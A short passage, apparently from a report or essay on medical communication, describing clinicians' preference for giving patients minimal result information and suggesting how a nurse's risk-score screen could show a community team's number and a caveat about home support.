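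The clinicians Nahar and colleagues consulted preferred patients to receive less information than even the best handouts contained. They would usually give the result, the next step and a number to call, without instructions for reading a marked-up image. Similarly, the nurse's screen could replace the list of past admissions with the community team's phone number and a note that the score does not account for help at home.
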